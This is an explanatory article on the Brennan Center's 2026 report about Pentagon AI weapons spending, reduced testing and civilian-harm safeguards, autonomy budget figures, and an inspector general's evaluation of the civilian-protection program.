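# The Brennan Center's 2026 report on weak safeguards for Pentagon AI weapons

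## The report and the terms needed to follow it

On 11 March 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, published a report on how the US military buys and uses artificial intelligence (AI). *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) argued that the Department of Defense was spending heavily on AI for surveillance, targeting and weapons while cutting the offices that oversee weapons testing and work to prevent civilian deaths. The department, which most people call the Pentagon after its headquarters, has also used the title Department of War since September 2025.

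Toh and Ayoub are both lawyers in the Center's Liberty and National Security Program. Toh was previously the senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch, and before that a legal adviser to the United Nations expert on freedom of expression. Ayoub works on surveillance and technology's effects on civil rights. The Center is nonpartisan, but it calls itself "part think tank, part advocacy group" and campaigns for its proposals in Congress and in court. The report, too, argues for tighter regulation. It is well documented, with 22 pages of argument, four pages of tables and 370 endnotes, and it criticizes rules written under both President Joe Biden and President Donald Trump.

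On 9 January, two months before the report came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force. By 28 February, US forces were striking Iran. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used AI to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that campaign. Toh and Ayoub mention the Iran strikes only in passing, and nearly all their evidence predates the war.

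### Terms

Much of the argument depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Toh and Ayoub give the example of a drone programmed to identify military installations and fire on them without anyone confirming the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same drone would be semi-autonomous if it found an installation and then waited for a person to confirm the target.

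A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, and a separate weapon then carries out the attack. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military, which combines satellite images, drone video, phone locations and other data to help commanders choose what to strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that human approval doesn't make such systems as safe as they can appear, because the software shapes the available choices before any human looks at them and people under time pressure struggle to verify what it recommends.

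Operational testing means having ordinary military users try a system under conditions close to combat. During development, engineers might show that a drone's camera software recognizes trucks in clear daytime video. In an operational test, a regular unit would use the drone at night, with smoke in the air and someone jamming the GPS signal.

### Where the safeguards act in a single drone strike

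Suppose Maven ranks a building as a probable weapons store and a unit sends an armed drone against it, but the building is a clinic. Several people had a chance to prevent the mistake, some of them years earlier.

The buyers act first, signing a contract for the drone or the software that sets the price and how much of the vendor's data and code the military may examine later. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that are exempt from many procurement rules and give companies more room to keep their intellectual property. If the buyers give up access at this point, the military may be unable to work out why the software confuses clinics with depots.

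Testing is the next opportunity to catch faults. Toh and Ayoub describe a plausible one: software mistakes a civilian structure for a military one because earlier damage or poor light partly hides it. A realistic test range is a good place to discover such a fault. For major weapons, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests.

Directive 3000.09 generally requires senior officials to review a drone that can select and strike targets by itself, both before development and before units receive it. A drone that waits for an operator's confirmation does not normally go through this review. The software that ranked the building seems to fall under a separate document, NSM-25, the 2024 national security memorandum on government use of AI. One strike can therefore involve two sets of rules, and Toh and Ayoub are cautious about the boundary between them.

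In the next step, target selection, an analyst should compare the software's suggestion with other intelligence, and someone should estimate how many civilians are nearby before a commander decides. The known weakness of this step is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence. No one makes these checks just before a fully autonomous drone fires, so people have to use their judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and why to launch it.

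The Pentagon has a framework for investigating civilian harm, but Toh and Ayoub point out that it does not address decisions made with the help of AI. After the strike, an investigator could examine the pilot, the munition and the intelligence file without asking how the software had ranked the building. Any fault in the software would then remain when it produced its next list.

The Pentagon buys, tests and approves a drone once for a whole fleet, so a fault that testers miss reaches every unit that flies it. Target selection and inquiry recur with every strike, so an analyst's lapse may affect only one attack. Hegseth cut staff at both ends of this process, in weapons testing and in civilian harm mitigation and response, the Pentagon's work to prevent, track, investigate and answer for harm to civilians.

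### Method and sources

The evidence comes from federal procurement data, other public records, and interviews with experts on AI and defense. Procurement data show who got paid, but they are much less informative about what a system does or whether it works, and they omit classified contracts. Agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency run AI programs that may not appear in the public figures. Even some unclassified work is hard to trace. The Center could not find a public record of the contract for Titan, Palantir's battlefield command system for the Army, and it had to take the value of a large data-labeling contract at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency from a press release.

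A contract's ceiling is the most it may cost, and its obligation is the money the government has committed so far. The two can differ greatly. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, for example, has a ceiling of $10 billion, of which Toh and Ayoub found $71 million obligated.

For the largest number attached to the report, Toh and Ayoub relied on spending forecasts, writing that AI-related program costs "could surpass $75 billion". Their examples include a contract worth up to $22 billion for soldiers' headsets that never produced an effective prototype. One day later, the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) said that the Pentagon had "allocated at least some $75 billion" to AI-driven programs since 2016. The forecasts do not support this considerably stronger claim, so the original wording is more reliable.

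### The argument in order

The report's argument starts with Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, and it is also paying for target-finding software, commercial AI models and the cloud computing they run on.

Toh and Ayoub then trace the defense revenue of two newer contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, earned $15 million from defense work in 2011 and $903 million in 2025. Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, earned $27 million in 2019 and $912 million in 2025. Among the 100 contractors with the highest defense revenue in 2025, Anduril had the fastest median annual growth since 2016, at 143 percent, and Palantir came fifth with 54 percent. These rates make the two companies look somewhat stronger than they are, because both started from very little and a list of the biggest earners in 2025 leaves out firms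 that shrank. Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion that year, more than 80 times as much as either.

According to Toh and Ayoub, the companies gained influence as they grew. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 total. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army. Four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, took commissions in the Army Reserve to advise on AI. Obadal has promised to stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances, and the Army says that the four executives will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub nevertheless argue that the industry has contributed to a push for shortcuts in buying and testing by claiming that AI decides who wins wars and that these firms are uniquely able to supply it.

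This is the weakest part of the argument. The lobbying, the appointments and the deregulation are on record, but Toh and Ayoub do not show that any company's efforts produced a particular cut. The complaint about red tape is also older than either firm. Palantir was founded in 2003, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) quotes a speech of 10 September 2001 in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld blamed burdensome rules for driving businesses away from the Pentagon.

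The fourth part, on gaps in the rules, covers price-disclosure requirements that no longer apply to many contracts, the waivers that NSM-25 permits, and the exceptions to senior review of autonomous weapons. The dangers that follow are software that performs worse in the field than in the laboratory, operators who defer to it, and killing that becomes abstract to the people doing it. Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct. Toh and Ayoub describe a "triple black box", in which national-security secrecy surrounds AI that is hard to explain, and company trade secrets cover both.

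The report recommends that the White House narrow the waivers in NSM-25 and that the Pentagon expand its testing office instead of shrinking it. The longest list of recommendations is for Congress and includes writing AI safeguards into law, limiting the exceptions to senior review, and requiring certified price data on contracts above $750,000 (the threshold in 2025 was $10 million). The report also calls on Congress to reform campaign finance, a long-standing Brennan Center cause that is only indirectly connected to the safety of any given weapon.

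### Evidence and prediction

Anyone can check much of this. Hegseth halved the testing office's staff and ended its contractor support. The contract sums are in federal databases, and the wording of the rules is public. For instance, the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required testing to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 version, issued under Biden, requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. On this point, the softening began before Hegseth took office.

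Toh and Ayoub write that AI failures on the battlefield "are likely to increase" unless Congress, the White House and the Pentagon adopt enforceable safeguards. They are more guarded about civilian deaths, writing that building unreliable AI into core combat functions "could" put civilians and aid workers in the line of fire. They give neither forecast a rate, a date or a baseline, so nobody will be able to judge the predictions just by counting later failures.

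The Brennan Center supports its case partly by analogy. It cites American start-ups' drones that performed poorly in Ukraine, Israeli targeting errors in Gaza, and the self-regulation that US aviation authorities allowed Boeing before two fatal crashes. The rest of its support is the inference that an office with half its staff will probably catch fewer faults. That seems sensible, but it would be more convincing with evidence of what the departed staff used to catch.

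### Reception

Neither the Pentagon nor any company that Toh and Ayoub discuss appears to have publicly replied to the report. Their general position is well known. Hegseth has called the pace of weapons buying "unacceptably slow", and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes him as repeatedly dismissing earlier caution about AI tools.

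The industry's case for speed appears at length in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sankar argues that China's progress leaves the United States no time for its old procurement habits. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, says investment in defense technology helps deter unnecessary wars. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, has watched service members juggle a dozen chat windows and copy information by hand from one machine to another, which is slow and can cause mistakes. His observation matters for the report's warning because people working without AI also hit the wrong targets, so the risk of using AI should be judged by comparing error rates with and without it. Toh and Ayoub provide only one such comparison, in which soldiers recognized tanks better than Maven's software did.

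Elsewhere the response came mostly from journalists and fellow critics. The Bulletin's feature, published in July, used the Center's revenue analysis and quoted Ayoub on how leading AI companies portray heavy regulation as a national security liability. The Nation (2026) made a related complaint in April, that Hegseth's January strategy gave no real guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict. *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, Joe Wilkins's March article for the technology site Futurism, brought the warnings to a wider audience. It wrongly described the $13.4 billion request as also paying for AI in maintenance, supply chains and administration. Toh and Ayoub had written that the figure does not include those costs.

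## What the $13.4 billion request covers

Futurism's mistake was easy to make because an official gave the $13.4 billion figure in answer to a question about AI. On 26 June 2025, the Pentagon briefed reporters on its budget request for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Brandi Vincent, a reporter for the defense technology site DefenseScoop, asked for the total request for AI. According to the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, an unnamed senior official replied with $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" and listed its parts, but gave no total for AI.

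| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion |
| Software and other technology that works across all the vehicles | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| Sum of the parts | $13.244 billion |

The transcript lists "$7.34 million" for the underwater systems, which must be a typing error. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million, and only with that amount do the parts add up to nearly the total.

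The amounts under the five headings add up to $156 million less than the $13.4 billion total. Rounding can only just explain the gap. The official rounded the total and the three largest amounts to the nearest $100 million, which could create a difference of up to $200 million. Some small items may also fall outside the five headings.

At the same briefing, the official announced $200 million for "automation and AI", but that money is for speeding up financial audits and is not part of the $13.4 billion. Adding it to the five parts would bring their sum to $13.444 billion, which rounds to $13.4 billion. However, the official listed it under $1.8 billion for auditing the Pentagon's own accounts, and Toh and Ayoub also keep it separate from autonomy in their appendix.

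### Why this is not the AI budget

The category covers uncrewed vehicles, whether or not they use AI. It includes the full cost of a drone that a pilot steers from a distant ground station. For drones that do use AI, it includes the cost of the engine and airframe as well as the software. The Navy's share was $5.3 billion and included three MQ-25s, drones that refuel other aircraft in flight and that few people worried about AI weapons have in mind.

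Other aircraft are much closer to the Brennan Center's concerns. Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, the Air Force is developing AI-enabled drones to fly missions alongside crewed squadrons. The program is forecast to cost $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. Replicator, which began under Biden, was meant to produce thousands of cheap, disposable drones and weapons. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon wants drones that can communicate with each other and keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators.

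The money is also hard to follow. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" and found the terms in the documents for 62 procurement lines and 286 others. A word search is imprecise, since a program might mention autonomy once and spend nearly all its money on something else. But it does show that the Pentagon assembled the $13.4 billion total from many programs, and a member of Congress who wanted to cut or question it would have to look in hundreds of places.

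The figure excludes much of the software that helps people choose targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on one such program, the Maven Smart System, through 2029. That is almost three times what it budgeted in 2024, but none of the five headings describes that kind of software. The figure also excludes AI inside ordinary weapons programs. When Vincent asked the military services her question, a Navy official replied that many of the Navy's weapon systems used AI but gave no amount.

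The $13.4 billion figure therefore overstates AI spending in one respect and understates it in another, and nobody can tell from public documents which error is larger. It is a fair measure of how much the Pentagon wanted to spend on unmanned vehicles, but a poor measure of spending on decision-support systems, the subject of many of the report's warnings.

### How much of the jump is real

The appendix to the report lists what the Pentagon requested each year under three headings (in millions of dollars):

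| Fiscal year | AI | AI-related | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 927 | – | 3,700 |
| 2021 | 871 | 789 (cloud computing) | 1,700 |
| 2022 | 874 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,100 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,800 | 1,400 (command and control) | – |
| 2025 | 1,800 | 1,400 (command and control) | – |
| 2026 | – | 200 (audit automation) | 13,400 |

The table's $1.8 billion for 2025 covers AI and its $13.4 billion for 2026 covers autonomy, so the two can't be compared directly, and the table doesn't give both figures for either year. The official at the briefing said that 2026 was the first year in which autonomy had its own budget section. The Pentagon had also given a figure for autonomy in 2020 and 2021, but it fell by more than half in a single year, which may mean that the Pentagon's definition of autonomy was unstable.

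Part of the increase is still real. The Navy official said that the service's $5.3 billion for autonomy was $2.2 billion more than in 2025, an increase of about 70 percent. The Navy alone therefore had $3.1 billion in 2025, although the table is blank for that year. If the rest of the Pentagon grew at the same rate, the 2025 equivalent of the $13.4 billion would be just under $8 billion. This is only a guess based on one service, but it suggests that spending on unmanned systems rose steeply, but not sevenfold.

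### The $75 billion estimate

Toh and Ayoub also give a larger figure, writing that AI-related program costs "could surpass $75 billion", but do not explain how they arrived at it. Their four examples total $66 billion: the soldiers' headsets (up to $22 billion), the Army's agreement with Palantir (up to $10 billion), the Air Force's autonomous aircraft (around $9 billion) and Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States ($25 billion). In the report's next paragraph, they mention a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which would bring the total to $75 billion.

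They may have reached the figure this way, but the sum reaches $75 billion without exceeding it. Their sentence is also about autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis, and they list the cloud contract separately as infrastructure. They may have used other forecasts that they do not name.

If the total is the sum of these five items, it mixes several kinds of money. The aircraft figure is a five-year forecast, the Palantir figure is a ten-year ceiling, and Congress has already appropriated the $25 billion for Golden Dome. Much of the Golden Dome money isn't for AI. At the 2025 briefing, a military official said it would pay for more interceptors, such as Patriot missiles, as well as new space-based interceptors and advanced sensors.

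The report's appendix lists only $139 million obligated for the headsets, less than 1 percent of the $22 billion ceiling. That entry dates from April 2025, when Anduril took over the work from Microsoft, so it may leave out earlier payments. The Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion of the $9 billion cloud contract. Including the Palantir contract, which had $71 million obligated, the three contracts have a combined ceiling of $41 billion and listed commitments of about $1.2 billion.

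Some contracts do run close to their limits. US Special Operations Command had obligated $906 million of a possible $968 million for Anduril's air defenses. But these examples show at most that a handful of programs might cost $75 billion over a decade or more if the Pentagon used every contract in full, and that some of this money would pay for AI.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

Congress does not appear to have published a total for 2026 autonomy funding to compare with the request. The Congressional Research Service puts the Pentagon's entire enacted 2026 budget at $1.01 trillion. Some of this came from a 2025 law passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. That law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. When the committee prepared its tables, the Pentagon had not yet told Congress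 in detail how it would spend some of that money.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), one autonomy office whose 2026 budget is known, received $225.9 million. The Pentagon set it up in 2025 under Special Operations Command, and it absorbed Replicator. In January 2026 it helped launch a $100 million contest for technology that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. In one successful entry, the company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions that machines can follow.

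In April, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for this group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described it as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. (The $75 billion in that headline is the 2027 request for drones and defenses against them, and has nothing to do with the Brennan Center's estimate.)

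Other accounts of the same request give $53.6 billion, and both numbers are correct. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group would get $1 billion from the regular budget and $53.6 billion from a new reconciliation bill, so 98 percent of its money depended on a bill that Congress had not yet written.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts. The largest, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned air, land and sea systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defenses against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion would go to logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Training and support for the systems' operators would receive $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion would fund the software and controls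 that let machines work together, the part closest to what most people mean by military AI.

DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) compared the $53.6 billion in the 2027 request with the previous year's $13.4 billion. The 2027 figure is four times as large, but it includes counter-drone weapons, for which the 2026 request listed a separate $3.1 billion. Without the counter-drone money, the 2027 figure is $39.2 billion, a little under three times the earlier one, and the Pentagon describes it as a multi-year investment. However, the comparison also leaves out some drones, because Collaborative Combat Aircraft belong to a further $21 billion in the 2027 request.

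The 2027 request contains something like an AI budget. It seeks $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified program called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $500 million for projects under Hegseth's AI strategy. All $48.9 billion was to come from the reconciliation bill. The Pentagon published these plans a month after the Brennan Center's report, so Toh and Ayoub could not have counted them.

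Officials have said little about how a small office would handle so much money. Jules Hurst, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, called the group "a pathfinder" that tests technology with companies and gives them live feedback. He said the military services would carry out many of the programs. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the money counts as research funding because drone technology now changes within weeks and the Pentagon does not want to commit to buying one design indefinitely. That is a sensible way to buy drones, but it gives testers less time with each version.

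### Where the money stands in December 2026

Hurst gave three reasons for putting the drone money in a reconciliation bill: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the funds, the increase was meant to be one-time, and the technology was changing fast. The choice was risky because the bill needs a majority to pass, and Republicans have not found one for the full amount.

On 22 July, the House passed its regular Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint for a new reconciliation package (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). The House Appropriations Committee lists $1 billion for DAWG in the funding bill, the full amount the Pentagon requested through the regular budget. The blueprint allowed only $60 billion of the $350 billion the administration wanted for defense (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). It passed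 by only two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a blueprint before the November elections.

On 12 November, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Hegseth called that sum the minimum, but Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026) reported that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that he also said any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Drone funding would then compete with the costs of those operations.

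The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Drones are among the stated priorities, but $9.4 billion is for Golden Dome and the bill also spends heavily on munitions, so it is unclear how much DAWG would receive. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that progress depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it.

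If the reconciliation money never arrives and the House figure becomes law, DAWG will have $1 billion. That is less than 2 percent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested, but more than four times what the group received in 2026. Critics who cite the request as current spending greatly overstate what the Pentagon is spending, but they are right that the budget is growing quickly.

### A command for autonomous warfare

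Hegseth is also building an organization to match the larger budget. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct operations, while the military services usually buy equipment and train people. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well, so that it can "fuse procurement with operations".

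The appeal of this arrangement is speed. Soldiers who find that the enemy can jam a drone could work directly with engineers on a fix, and officers near the front would control more of the money. But the decision to buy a weapon would also move closer to the people who want it quickly, which makes a separate check on whether it works more important.

Owen West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. West took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo the two issued on 30 November and reported its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to discuss the new authorities with Congress by 31 December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January, and have the command ready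 to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorized by law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could therefore give the new organization some of its powers without a vote, but Congress would still have to approve the money.

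## The offices meant to prevent civilian harm

Before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon's work to prevent civilian harm cost an estimated $80 million a year across all the commands, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). That is about 0.6 percent of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy, so saving money can hardly have been the main reason for the cuts.

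### What Congress and the Pentagon set up

Most of the program dates from the Biden administration, but its legal basis is older. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Congress told the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. The provision is a note to section 134 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. The policy must include a way for the public to report casualties and a way to learn from past ones.

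Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, estimated in 2021 that US operations in seven countries had killed more than 20,000 civilians, as Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* recounts. After press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a reform plan. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* came out in August 2022, with 11 objectives divided into 133 actions. The Pentagon gave itself until the end of September 2025 to finish, but 99 of the actions were due within the first 13 months, an optimistic schedule because it had not yet hired most of the people who would do the work.

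The plan was temporary. The lasting policy is Instruction 3000.17, which the Pentagon issued in December 2023 to satisfy the 2018 law. It assigns duties and sets procedures for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm. A separate law, section 184 of Title 10, requires the Pentagon to run the Civilian Protection Center, which the Army opened in 2023, and gives the Center nine purposes. Hegseth could cancel the plan on his own authority, but only Congress can repeal the two laws.

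### Before and after a strike

Suppose again that Maven has ranked a clinic as a probable weapons store. At the regional command, a civilian environment team maps where people live and which buildings, power lines and water supplies they depend on, so planners can foresee how a strike would affect the neighborhood. Specialists may also watch who goes in and out of the building, NPR's Tom Bowman explained in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). Families regularly coming and going would suggest that it isn't a weapons store. If the building is a military target, the specialists can advise using a smaller bomb.

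A red team then argues against the plan by looking for other explanations of the evidence and asking whether planners' expectations shaped how they read it. The Pentagon introduced red teams to counter ordinary human bias, but they are also well placed to catch automation bias, because their job is to doubt a target everyone else has accepted.

If reports of civilian deaths follow the strike, a civilian harm assessment cell collects them, judges whether a US weapon caused the deaths and passes on any lessons. A shared database was supposed to hold these records in one format for every command, so that analysts could see whether the same kind of mistake kept happening.

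The Center trained and advised all these people. Its civilian staff included 12 veterans with experience in targeting, intelligence, civil affairs or humanitarian work, according to the Daily Herald, and it gave basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and the State Department. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people across the program, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group. A CIVIC staff member wrote the Just Security article. The program's staff could only advise commanders, who still decided what to strike.

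### How the program shrank

In February 2025, soon after Hegseth took office, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and Instruction 3000.17, and its acting secretary called the program redundant.

Hegseth polled the top commanders on whether to cut the staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands declined all three options and asked to keep the whole program. Because the poll did not offer the option of leaving the program alone, the nine votes show only that those commanders wanted the smallest cut available. Defense One's description of the result as a unanimous rebuff to Hegseth is therefore a little too strong. Central Command explicitly asked to keep all 16 of its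 specialists and warned that cutting them would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

In March, managers told staff that the policy office and the Center would both close, according to Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. On 29 May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal section 184, the law that requires the Center to exist, but Congress has not done so. In June the Pentagon's budget estimates for fiscal 2026 cut the program's funding and eliminated positions at the commands, the military services and headquarters. The Army also stopped paying for the database, which was due to come into use on 1 October 2025.

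By April 2026, Hegseth still had not announced a decision on the February proposals. The program shrank anyway, as people left or took other jobs and offices stopped work they expected him to cancel. One command official said they were unwilling to spend resources on a program that might soon change significantly.

Counts of the losses differ:

| Group | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
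| Whole program | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Whole program | More than 160 | About 10 percent of the original staff | Just Security |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 | Center's annual report |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | Admiral Brad Cooper |

The Center's numbers are the most reliable because they come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) published them before the Pentagon released the report. The numbers cover January to December 2025. The nine people who remained were seven civilians and two service members.

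Central Command had 16 specialists in early 2025. In May 2026 its commander, Cooper, told senators that nine of its ten specialists had moved to new positions in the past year, Stars and Stripes reported. Both figures could be right, because the team may have shrunk to ten before the period Cooper was describing.

Congress restored some of the money, appropriating $11.6 million for fiscal 2026 under the label "conflict operations analysis", according to information that CIVIC obtained. The Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million. CIVIC could not establish whether any of the $11.6 million had gone to civilian protection. The 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding.

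The cuts also affected Southern Command, which covers Latin America. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit its records of civilian casualties to the command and learned that there was no way to do so. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center, which left the Center's staff of nine to handle the command's paperwork.

### The inspector general's evaluation

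The fullest official account is evaluation DOWIG-2026-084, which the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), completed on 13 May 2026. The evaluators began in October 2024, before Trump won a second term, and finished their fieldwork in September 2025. They asked the military services, commands and intelligence agencies for evidence of progress on all 133 actions. They also visited the Center and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside organizations, including Airwars and Human Rights Watch.

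The evaluators concluded that, as of February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. (An appendix to the evaluation gives the counts as six and five.) These labels were generous. An action counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of the offices responsible had finished it, were on schedule, or were late but likely to finish by the end of fiscal 2025. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. In principle, an objective could therefore be labeled mostly complete even if no office had finished any of its actions.

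The database objective was among those rated mostly complete, and the Army had delivered three of five planned test versions. But users who tried the database found it unusable, with serious faults in its data management and interfaces. It might not have worked by October 2025 even with full funding.

By July 2025 the evaluators considered all 11 objectives at risk because offices had stopped working on them. None was complete at the end of September. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed this, saying that one objective, creating a steering committee, had been completed by December 2024. The evaluators were not persuaded, because the committee had not met since that month and policy officials had refused to let them watch a meeting or see the tool for tracking progress.

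The evidence of a decline after February 2025 is convincing because the evaluators used the same criteria before and after. But they measured whether offices had hired people, written policies and run courses, not whether any of this protected civilians. Their fieldwork also ended five months before the war with Iran.

### Problems that came before Hegseth

Some of the delay was unrelated to the cuts. In February 2025, the evaluators already judged that ten actions might miss the deadline and that the work on four more might not achieve the plan's goals.

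Hiring was slow. Fourteen offices told the DoD Inspector General that they had trouble finding and training qualified people. The military had no career track for this work and no standard way to identify people with the right skills, so each office had to search on its own. Late hiring delayed other tasks. For example, the commands were supposed to assess how well US allies protect civilians, but the policy office did not finish the standards for these assessments until October 2024, about a year after the first assessments were due.

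The steering committee was also weak. Its three chairs were among the most senior officials in the Pentagon, yet it did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into a three-year plan. Even then, it assigned some actions to "combatant commands" without specifying who was responsible. It relied on offices to report their own progress. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports and asked for documents, but the evaluators could not confirm this.

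Protection was therefore already uneven before any staff lost their jobs. By February 2025, only five of ten commands had drafted their own civilian-harm policies, and three could show that their operational plans partly covered the civilian environment. Few had practiced using their assessment cells. The Joint Staff had not set a standard level of certainty for identifying a target before a strike, although it denied that the plan required one.

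None of this supports closing the program. Slow hiring is a reason to speed up hiring, and the Center and the Joint Staff could have developed the missing standards. But the Pentagon never had a complete system, so comparisons between 2026 and 2024 that assume it did are misleading.

### Whether the Pentagon is breaking the law

The DoD Inspector General wrote that the Pentagon "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17, the policy the 2018 law requires. No law requires the action plan, but the plan was supposed to supply the staff and tools the Pentagon needs to comply. The Center has a similar problem, because it needed the database for three of the nine purposes the law gives it.

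Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the evaluators' conclusion in a December 2025 memo. He argued that the Pentagon had obeyed the 2018 law by naming the senior official, and that it was obeying section 184 because the Center still had full-time staff. The evaluators replied that the official must also develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and that the law gives the Center specific work to do. Their argument is stronger, because Colby's reading would let the Pentagon satisfy Congress by naming an official and keeping an office staffed, even if nobody did the work the laws require.

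Some critics have overstated the evaluation. Just Security describes it as finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. In May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The critics may be right, but the evaluators wrote "may not comply" and did not examine every duty in the two laws.

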